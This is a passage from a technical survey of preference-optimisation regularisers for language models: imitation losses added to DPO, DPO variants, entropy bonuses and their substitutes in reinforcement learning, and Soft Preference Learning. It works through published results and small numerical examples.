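| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 17.27% | 21.01% | 13.69% | 13.85% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 are chat benchmarks that GPT-4 also judged, the second by comparing each answer with one from GPT-4 itself.

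Neither win rate over DPO differs reliably from 50%. With 150 independent judgements and no ties, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/150}$, or 4.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 64% for the Mistral series and from 46% to 62% for Gemma. If the methods were equally good, a result at least as far from 50% would occur about 14% of the time for Mistral and 33% for Gemma. Pooling the two gives a win rate of 55% over 300 judgements, and a result at least that far from 50% would still occur about 8% of the time. Ties seem to count as half a win and would make the estimates more precise, but Mistral's 56% would pass the usual 5% threshold only if more than two-fifths of the judgements were ties. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power takes nearly 800 judgements.

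The AlpacaEval results for Gemma are also well within the noise, since a win rate on the benchmark's 805 questions has a standard error of more than a point. The 3.7-point gain for Mistral is more suggestive. All the benchmark differences favour RPO, but they aren't independent confirmations because the models in each series share their training data. The clearest effect was on the log-probability of preferred responses, which the imitation loss acts on directly and which stayed notably higher under RPO than under DPO.

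Anyone copying the recipe should check what the 0.005 multiplies. In the formula, the imitation coefficient is $\eta\beta$, so at the start of training the imitation loss pulls on the preferred response 1% as strongly as DPO does. If the code instead multiplies the imitation loss by 0.005 directly, the two pulls start out equal at $\beta = 0.01$. The paper's list of training settings is also confusing, because its "eta" row contains 0.01 and 0.05, which are probably the values of $\beta$.

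### Related forms of the loss

The strongest evidence for the term comes from reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had Llama-2-70B-Chat write up to 30 solutions to each problem and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They trained on DPO plus an imitation loss on the correct solutions, then repeated the process with the new model as both generator and reference. The first round gave these accuracies:

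| Test | Before training | Imitation only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.5% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, combining the two losses beat either loss alone by a wide margin, while on MATH imitation alone achieved most of the gain. Imitating the correct solutions first and then running DPO scored only 60.3% on GSM8K, and preferred solutions lost more log-probability than when DPO started from the chat model. Imitation alone made the incorrect solutions more likely as well as the correct ones. Three further rounds of the combined method raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%.

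Pang's team set $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and divided the imitation loss by the length of the solution. Cho and colleagues warn that at these values imitation outweighs DPO at least tenfold in the update to the preferred response. This is true if the imitation loss is summed over tokens, but with Pang's averaging, the loss on a 200-token solution has an effective coefficient of $1/200 = 0.005$. DPO's coefficient is 0.05 at the start of training, which makes it ten times stronger.

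In either case, Cho and colleagues are right that the balance shifts during training. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, but the imitation coefficient stays fixed. In the 200-token example, imitation has the stronger influence once the difference in implicit reward exceeds about 2.9.

Meta used a similar term, with a coefficient of 0.2, for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped keep the desired formatting and stopped the log-probability of preferred responses from falling. Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once, which Meta suspected caused repeated endings and abrupt stops. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports the same coefficient and calls the term crucial for performance.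 The open-source training library TRL can combine the DPO and imitation losses with a weight for each, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows. Lambert notes that developers can add the same term when training a reward model on preference pairs.

DPO-Positive penalises the preferred response only if it falls below its reference probability. As Cho and colleagues give it, the loss is

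$$-\ln\sigma\Big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) - \lambda\max\big(0, -\hat r(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

The policy can offset this penalty by making the rejected response even less likely. In the first table above, the unintended policy gave the preferred response a probability of 0.04 and the rejected one 0.001. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty cancels this policy's whole margin, but lowering the rejected response's probability to 0.0001 restores the margin. An ordinary imitation loss lies outside the sigmoid, so making the rejected response less likely cannot cancel it.

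Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO, which limits how much lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss. It replaces that probability in the margin with a mixture, $\lambda\pi(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, which cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$. For a single pair, as long as the loss keeps falling, the preferred response therefore keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a preferred response that starts at probability 0.4 cannot then drop below 0.2.

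ORPO, a 2024 method by Hong, Lee and Thorne, drops the reference model and combines an SFT (imitation) loss with a term that compares the odds of the two responses. Without a reference model, the SFT loss is the only term that trains the policy to reproduce particular text. Another variant keeps the reference model but gives entropy its own weight in the DPO loss.

### When imitation holds the policy back

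In recent tests, the imitation loss consistently stabilised training, but the best strength for it varied. In *GroupDPO* (2026), which extends DPO from pairs to larger groups of responses, an imitation loss with a coefficient of 1 improved average results for every method and both models tested. Without it, several methods collapsed after early gains.

For general chat, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2.0 result at 0.03. At 0.5, the imitation term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. A small coefficient may suit chat because the preferred answer is often just the better of two, whereas a correct solution to a maths problem is worth copying closely.

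In *Building Math Agents*, adding the imitation loss lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH. Each drop is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the test runs are independent, but accuracy fell on both benchmarks.

The imitation term raised the likelihood of preferred responses, as intended. In the third round of training, their average log-probability was −126 with the term and −166 without it. But the gap between preferred and rejected responses was smaller, at 96 nats instead of 184. The paper suggests that imitation narrowed the range of solutions the model produced, which left less to learn from in later rounds. A higher likelihood for preferred responses is therefore not enough to show that a run is going well.

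The starting model seems to explain part of the disagreement with Pang's results. The Gemma model had already trained for three passes on up to 510,000 worked solutions. When the same experiment started from a model with only 100 updates of this training, the imitation loss raised accuracy from 57.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 27.9% to 30.1% on MATH. Lower learning rates and fresh samples from the current model also prevented the reasoning collapse seen in early runs, so a developer can try both before adding another loss.

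Mediocre preferred responses create a different problem, because the imitation loss can keep the policy from improving on them. A preference label means only that one response beat another, so both may be poor. DPO trains the policy away from the worse response, which can leave it favouring a response outside the pair. In the made-up case this was the opposite answer, but it could also be an answer better than either in the pair. The imitation loss discourages both outcomes, since with one preferred response per prompt it is lowest when the policy gives that response every time, however good or bad it is.

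Liu's theorem has the same limit, since it guarantees only a policy about as good as those the data cover. None of the experiments here varied the quality of the preferred responses while holding everything else fixed, so the size of this drawback is unknown.

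## Add an entropy bonus during reinforcement learning

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping more than one next token likely. It needs no reference model or trusted text, which makes it the simplest regulariser to add. It has worked well in robotics and games, where a system often chooses among only a few actions. Results have been mixed for language models, which choose among 100,000 or more tokens at every step. Several recent methods omit the bonus and instead change the policy updates to slow the fall in entropy.

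### The token-level bonus and its gradient

At each position $t$ the model gives every token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_v$. The entropy at that position is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v = \ln\sum_v e^{z_v} - \sum_v p_v z_v$$

The second form follows from $\ln p_v = z_v - \ln\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Training code already computes the scores, so it can calculate $H_t$ exactly. The bonus is the average of $H_t$ over the positions in the sampled responses, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$.

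Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, give its gradient with respect to the scores:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -p_v\,(\ln p_v + H)$$

The sign depends on whether a token's surprise, $-\ln p_v$, is above or below the entropy, which is the average surprise. Suppose only three tokens are possible and the entropy is 0.358.

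| Probability | Surprise | Push on the token's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.227 |
| 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.185 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.042 |

The bonus lowers the score of the likely token and raises the other two. It depends only on the tokens' probabilities, so it changes the scores of a good synonym and a typo by the same amount if they are equally probable.

The entropy of a whole response equals the expected sum of the token entropies along it, but its gradient is different. The usual token-level bonus treats the sampled text as fixed and changes only the distribution at each position. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives the full gradient:

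$$\nabla H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_h \nabla\ln\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h}) \sum_{t\ge h}\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

This formula credits each token with the randomness of everything that follows it. Suppose a model answers only "Yes" half the time, and otherwise starts with "Because" followed by one of 100 equally likely continuations. The token-level bonus doesn't change the split between "Yes" and "Because", since an even split already has the highest entropy that two options allow. Whole-response entropy is highest when all 101 responses are equally likely, so a bonus on it would push the model to start with "Because" about 99% of the time. The whole-response bonus also favours longer responses, and developers can weight it separately.

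### Why a large vocabulary is a problem

Consider two policies that write 500-token answers with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The first chooses between two equally good words at every fourth position and makes no mistakes. Its average entropy is $0.693/4 = 0.17$ nats per token. The second gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at every position and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over all the others. Its average entropy is also 0.17:

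$$-0.99\ln 0.99 + 0.01\ln\frac{99{,}999}{0.01} = 0.010 + 0.161 = 0.171$$

The two policies receive about the same bonus. But the second has only a $0.99^{500} = 0.7\%$ chance of finishing an answer without a wrong token, and writes five wrong tokens per answer on average. If it put the whole 0.01 on a single alternative, its entropy would be only 0.056. A policy can therefore increase its bonus efficiently by spreading a little probability over thousands of wrong tokens.

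*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection. Most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain given the tokens before them, so forcing high entropy on all of them can corrupt an entire response.

Shen's theory shows how this cost grows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the gradient that remains when training stalls, $L$ the maximum response length, $V$ the vocabulary size and $N$ the number of best responses. With a bonus on summed entropy, the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

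$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\alpha C} + \alpha L\ln\frac{V}{N^{1/L}}$$

where $C$ depends on how well the policy covers the best responses. Without the bonus, the limit is proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, so the first term is an improvement when $\varepsilon$ is small. The second term is the bias that the bonus adds. With $\alpha = 0.002$ and one best response, it is 0.46 for a game with 10 actions and 100 steps. For a 1,000-token response from a vocabulary of 100,000, it is 23, although a correct answer earns only 1.

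These are upper limits, so a large value does not prove that the bonus is harmful. Averaging entropy over positions in effect divides $\alpha$ by the length, which shrinks the bias to 0.023 but makes the factor $1/(2\alpha)$ in the first term 1,000 times larger. In Shen's small simulation with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

### Why entropy falls during training

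Shen proves that, for a simple softmax policy, the policy gradient is no larger than twice the entropy. A nearly deterministic policy therefore learns almost nothing more, whether or not its answers are good.

The direction in which entropy moves depends on each token's advantage, which is the response's score minus the baseline. GRPO usually also divides this by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Chen and colleagues show that an update on token $a$ with advantage $A$ changes entropy in proportion to

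$$-A\Big[p_a(\ln p_a + H) - \sum_v p_v^2(\ln p_v + H)\Big]$$

In the three-token case, a small step that reinforces the likely token lowers entropy by 0.040 times the step size. Reinforcing the token with probability 0.09 raises entropy by 0.372 times the step size, and reinforcing the token with probability 0.01 raises it by 0.230 times the step size. A negative advantage reverses the direction of each change.

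Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, argue that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the fall in entropy. The model samples likely tokens most often, so rewarding its samples makes those tokens even more likely. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics with a verifiable reward. Ordinary training ended with an entropy of 0.018. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages gave 0.015, and training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages gave 0.884.

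Sampling frequency alone cannot explain the experiment's clear result. If every sampled token had the same positive advantage, the likely token would lower entropy slightly 90% of the time, the other two would raise it sharply the rest of the time, and for small steps the effects would cancel exactly. Entropy falls when more probable tokens tend to have higher advantages. The average update lowers entropy by 0.036 times the step size if only the 0.90 token is correct, and raises it by 0.033 times the step size if only the 0.09 token is correct. Jin's team credits earlier work by Cui and colleagues with describing this covariance. A pretrained model's most likely answer to a problem is often right, so training mostly reinforces answers that were already likely.

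Reusing samples makes entropy fall more steeply. Jin's team measured an entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two, and 0.018 with four.

Sampling noise can also lower entropy. Suppose a policy answers yes 90% of the time and is then trained to match exactly the share of yes answers in ten of its own samples. On average the new policy still says yes 90% of the time, but there is a 35% chance that all ten samples were yes, in which case it never says no again. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated training on a model's own samples lowers expected entropy even when the average update is zero. The proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update, which may not hold for a real network. In the paper's reinforcement learning runs, which used a right-or-wrong reward,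 subtracting a baseline made the updates less noisy and slowed the fall in entropy.

Part of the fall may be harmless. If a fraction $\rho$ of responses is correct, whole-response entropy splits into three parts:

$$H(\pi) = h(\rho) + \rho H^+ + (1-\rho)H^-$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the entropies among correct and incorrect responses, and $h(\rho)$, at most 0.69, is the entropy of whether a response is correct. Huang and colleagues found that incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If $H^+ = 20$ and $H^- = 60$, total entropy falls from 44.7 to 28.5 when accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. Using a bonus to restore the lost entropy could therefore bring back wrong answers.

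### What happened when developers added the bonus

Mistral tried an entropy bonus while developing its first reasoning model. Its technical report, *Magistral* (2025), describes two runs on a 3-billion-parameter model with the same bonus coefficient. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data contained only mathematics, but rose far too high when the data also included code. Both runs used a verifiable reward, which came from a rule-based check of the final answer or a set of program tests, with small adjustments for format, length and language.

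An entropy coefficient tuned on one dataset may fail on the next, because the reward's effect on entropy depends on the prompts, while a fixed coefficient applies much the same pressure whatever the data. Jin's team found that less varied training problems generally led to lower entropy, which fits Mistral's result. Mistral listed the bonus among its unsuccessful approaches but published only the entropy curves for these runs, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

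Other teams did measure accuracy. The table shows how the average score on mathematics benchmarks changed when they added an entropy bonus to GRPO. All of them used a verifiable reward.

| Experiment | Model | Coefficient | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fixed | +0.3 |
| Shen | DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | Fixed | +0.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fixed | −1.0 |
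| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | −0.1 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Adjusted, entropy target 0.20 | −1.9 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Adjusted, entropy target 0.37 | +0.4 |

Some of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 questions, so most of these changes could be noise. The bonus had a clearer effect on confidence. After plain GRPO, Jin's model gave higher probability to both its right and its wrong answers, and the gap between them narrowed. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced this overconfidence, and a negative coefficient made it worse.

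Shen's remedy, AEnt, computes entropy over only the more likely tokens at each position, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. It also adjusts the bonus's coefficient during training. The coefficient rises by a fixed multiple of the shortfall when entropy falls below a chosen range, and drops by the same multiple of the excess when entropy goes above it. In one run the range was 0.15 to 0.24, the multiple was 0.002 and the coefficient started at 0.002. An entropy of 0.05 would have raised the coefficient by 0.0002, or 10% of its starting value.

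AEnt's average scores were 1.8 and 2.7 points above GRPO's in Shen's two settings. It reached GRPO's best score in 35 GPU-hours instead of 57 in the first setting, and 186 instead of 237 in the second. Shen compared each method's best checkpoint, chosen by test score, which tends to inflate all the results. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, AEnt led by 2.5 points in each setting, or three more correct answers out of 120 attempts.

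Why AEnt works is also unclear. Under Shen's definition of the reduced set, the first setting dropped the least likely 33% of tokens. That would leave about 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, and the logarithm in the bias term would shrink only from 11.9 to 11.5. The adjusted coefficient doesn't explain the higher scores either, since a constant coefficient scored about the same in a direct comparison. Adjusting the coefficient did prevent a late surge in entropy that came with longer answers and repeated reasoning.

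### When variety helps

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of an entropy bonus depended on the task. They used a whole-response bonus and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The bonus helped on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, but hurt on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Penalising entropy had the opposite effect on each task.

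To explain the difference, they counted the distinct correct solutions per problem on four tasks. They compared these counts with the effect of the bonus on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
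| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The pattern makes sense because a policy gains little from varying its answers when a problem has only one solution. But it rests on only four tasks, which also differ in other ways. The bonus lowered pass@8 on the first two tasks even though that metric rewards variety, so the loss in accuracy must have outweighed the benefit of more varied answers.

Their own method, differential smoothing, subtracts a multiple of the log-probability from the advantage of each correct response, which favours unusual solutions. It adds a smaller multiple to the advantage of each incorrect response, which penalises unusual mistakes more heavily. With multiples of 0.03 and 0.01, pass@k on Countdown was about 4% higher than with GRPO at every number of attempts. On the mathematics benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7.

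### Substitutes for the bonus

The simplest substitute for an entropy bonus is to raise the upper limit at which PPO and GRPO clip a token's probability ratio. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates from a batch once its probability has risen by 20%. This mainly restricts rare tokens. A token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 never meets the limit, which would be 1.08. If its probability rises by the maximum in every batch, a token needs about 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 with a limit of 0.2, and about 16 with a limit of 0.28.

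Jin's team found that raising the upper limit to 0.28 increased entropy from 0.018 to 0.539. The lower limit stops a penalised token's probability from falling too far in one batch, and tightening it from 0.2 to 0.12 also raised entropy, to 0.047. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that both effects occur under certain conditions even when rewards are random.

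*Magistral* raised the upper clipping limit instead of adding an entropy bonus, because the higher limit kept entropy up on mathematics and let it decline on the mixed data. Its developers still had to adjust the limit by hand between 0.26 and 0.28. Clipping also has no effect when each batch gets only one update, because the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's is then exactly 1.

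Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds tokens whose log-probability and advantage are both well above average, or both well below, and drops a few of them from the update. A related method, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to such tokens instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, gives a Clip-Cov ratio of 0.0002, or 200 tokens in a million.

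Kang and colleagues propose an entropy floor, ERA. It measures entropy over only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in a response, where the text could continue in different ways, so the other tokens can stay nearly certain. If this entropy drops below a threshold and the response has a positive advantage, the code doubles the model's raw token scores before computing the update and halves the advantage. Sampling still uses the original scores.

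Doubling the scores makes the policy look more certain than it is. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the update uses 0.988 and 0.012 instead. Reinforcing the likely token then raises its score by 0.012 instead of 0.1, while reinforcing the rare token raises its score by 0.988 instead of 0.9. Entropy recovers because the likely token gains much less each time it appears. Kang and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that entropy stays above a fixed level. On six mathematics benchmarks with a verifiable reward, ERA averaged 50.2%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO.

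These methods rank differently across studies. Three teams compared Clip-Cov with GRPO after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of mathematics problems. Clip-Cov's average score was 1.7 points higher than GRPO's in Chen's tests, equal in Jin's and 1.6 points lower in Kang's. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that any of these methods is better than another.

Jin's results show a larger effect on repeated attempts than on single ones:

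| Method | Entropy | Single attempt | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Bonus, entropy target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Higher upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |

Entropy varies thirtyfold between these runs, but single-attempt accuracy varies by no more than 1.4 points. Making one update per batch recovered most of the lost pass@64, so it is worth trying before adding any new term, although it requires generating more text per update.

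Higher entropy may reduce accuracy on other tasks. In Jin's experiment, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test outside the training data, was 12.4% for GRPO with four updates, 6.3% with the adjusted bonus and 5.9% with the higher limit, possibly because a single wrong token can break a program. But Chen's team, using the same model, found slightly better coding results with a bonus (17.3%) than without one (15.8%).

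### How far the results carry over to learned rewards

All these results come from training with verifiable rewards. The gradient of the bonus, the problem of a large vocabulary, and the link between advantage and probability are the same for any reward. The benefits are much less certain to carry over to learned rewards, because a learned reward can be inaccurate for the unusual responses that a bonus encourages.

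In the four-response example, where the reward model overrates the worst response, D, the optimal policy with an entropy bonus as the only regulariser is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. Its true reward is at most 0.25 at any coefficient, compared with 0.79 for the reference model. Even an infinitely strong bonus makes all four responses equally likely, which raises D's probability from its original 0.01 to 0.25.

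Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty can also do harm. At $\beta = 1$, a bonus with $\alpha = 0.5$ raises D's probability from 0.03 to 0.07 and lowers the true reward from 0.86 to 0.74, below the reference model's. Exploration also makes the exploit easier to find. If D's probability rises from 1% to 3%, the share of eight-sample groups that contain it rises from 8% to 22%.

Differential smoothing would be risky here for the same reason. The developer has to know which responses are correct, and one who treated a high score as a sign of correctness would give D the largest bonus, because D is both the highest-scoring response and the rarest.

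A learned reward model may make entropy fall faster than a right-or-wrong reward does, which would strengthen the case for a remedy. When all the answers to a prompt are correct, a right-or-wrong reward gives them all an advantage of zero, and training on that prompt stops. A reward model nearly always gives them different scores. If half the answers in a group score 1.00 and half score 0.99, GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half were right and half wrong. Training then keeps narrowing the policy in response to differences that may be only noise in the reward model.

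Open-ended requests also have many acceptable answers, so Gai's pattern suggests that variety would help more there than in mathematics, though extending the pattern from puzzles to conversation is a guess. Stray tokens would also do more harm in conversation, because a user reads the whole reply, while a check of the final answer ignores an odd word in the reasoning. A team training on a learned reward should therefore keep its KL penalty when it tries an entropy bonus, and have people or a stronger reward model judge the answers.

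## Weight diversity and closeness to the reference separately

A KL penalty uses one coefficient to control both how varied a policy's answers are and how close they stay to the reference model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives each its own coefficient. Other methods change the reward so that training aims for an even spread over all the good answers. These methods can preserve variety when the reward is accurate, but if the reward for an answer is too high, they can make that answer more common.

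### Two coefficients instead of one

SPL splits the KL penalty into its two parts, giving entropy the weight $\alpha$ and cross-entropy to the reference the weight $\beta$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

When $\alpha = \beta$, this is the ordinary KL penalty. Setting $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$ adds an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha - \beta$ to that penalty, so $\alpha$ is now the total weight on entropy, whereas before it was the weight of the bonus alone.

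To find the optimum, write all three terms as one average over the policy's responses:

$$J(\pi) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\pi(y) - \frac{r(y) + \beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\alpha}\right] = \alpha\ln Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

The objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Raising $\alpha$ weakens the effect of both the reward and the reference model, while lowering $\beta$ weakens only the effect of the reference model.

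Solving for the reward gives $r = \alpha\ln\pi^* - \beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\ln Z$. As in DPO, the $Z$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$L_{\text{SPL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose labellers split evenly over a pair of responses, and the reference model gives one a log-probability 20 nats higher than the other. DPO leaves that gap unchanged. With $\alpha = 2\beta$, the average SPL gradient reaches zero only when the gap has shrunk to 10 nats, so SPL brings the two probabilities closer together even though the labellers have no overall preference.

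### A population that splits 80/20

Suppose 80% of labellers prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the reference model gives both the same probability. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these labels scores the majority answer $\ln 4$ higher. The optimal policy then favours it by odds of $4^{1/\alpha}$ to 1.

| $\alpha$ | Majority answer | Chance that ten samples include the minority answer |
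|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 45% |
| 1 | 80% | 89% |

An ordinary KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, also produces the first row. The reward model has learned the split correctly, but the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one side.

At $\alpha = 1$ the policy reproduces the population's split, but only because the reference gives both answers equal probability. If the reference favoured the majority answer by 20 nats, that answer's odds would be $e^2 = 7.4$ times higher even at $\beta = 0.1$, and its share would be 97%. Such gaps are common between long responses. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled pairs of responses and found that the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much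 more even.

### Why this differs from a higher sampling temperature

Developers usually get more variety by raising the sampling temperature $t$, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. SPL's optimum does the same to the probabilities of whole responses under the DPO optimum for the same $\beta$, using the power $\beta/\alpha$, so $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole responses.

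Suppose a model starts a greeting with "Good" 60% of the time, followed by "morning" (70%) or "evening" (30%), and otherwise says only "Hello".

| Greeting | Original | Token temperature 2 | Whole-response temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good morning | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Hello | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Good evening | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Token temperature makes "Hello" the most likely greeting, because "Good morning" loses probability at two steps. Whole-response temperature always preserves the order.

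However, preserving the order does not keep out nonsense. If a model gives one good answer nearly all the probability and a million nonsense strings $10^{-10}$ each, then at a whole-response temperature of 2 the nonsense strings together get 91%. SPL models do much better than this in practice, probably because the loss compares only pairs of fluent responses from the dataset, so training evens out the odds between those and has little direct effect on nonsense. Reinforcement learning on the same objective lacks this protection because it rewards all entropy, including entropy that comes from nonsense.

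### Entropy does not replace the anchor

In the four-response example, where the reward model overrates the worst answer, D, the SPL optimum shows what each coefficient does:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | True reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.65 | −0.30 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 1.29 |
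| 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

With $\beta$ held at 0.2, raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1 cuts the policy's probability of D from 0.65 to 0.36, though further increases cannot bring it below 0.25. With $\alpha$ held at 1, cutting $\beta$ from 1 to 0.2 raises the probability of D from 0.03 to 0.36. The entropy term limits how far the policy concentrates on D, while the cross-entropy term penalises D for being rare under the reference. A developer who wants more variety under a learned reward should therefore raise $\alpha$ and leave $\beta$ unchanged.

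Encouraging variety makes poor answers more likely, even when the reward is correct. If the reward model scored D correctly at −1, the policy with $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$ would give the poor answer C a probability of 0.002. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 would make A and B nearly equally likely, but it would also raise C's probability to 0.13.

### Experiments on chat, mathematics and calibration

For chat, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 40,000 human preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and varied $\alpha/\beta$ from 1, which is plain DPO, to 11. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, which they computed from 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at a higher token temperature in all nine combinations. When DPO also used sampling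 filters that discard unlikely tokens, SPL did better in six of the nine.

At a token temperature of 1.4, some of DPO's two-sentence stories became strings of non-words. SPL at $\alpha/\beta = 2$ gave similar variety with far fewer such errors. SPL's quality also fell at high settings, and its best results came with $\alpha$ well below 1, the value that would reproduce the population's split.

The mathematics experiment tested whether variety helps a model that gets many attempts. Slocum's team trained another Mistral model on UltraFeedback's general preference pairs, then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. They used correctness checks only for testing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within one attempt and within 128.

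| Problems | DPO, 1 | SPL 1.1, 1 | DPO, 128 | DPO at temperature 1.1, 128 | SPL 1.1, 128 | SPL 1.2, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1.4 | 1.2 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 9.0 | 5.8 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH, medium | 5.4 | 3.4 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K, easy | 34.2 | 24.3 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
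| MATH, easy | 22.5 | 18.0 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 92.6 | 86.1 |

SPL helped only when the model had many attempts at hard problems. DPO did better in every row of the table with a single attempt, and on medium problems it was still ahead with 128 attempts.

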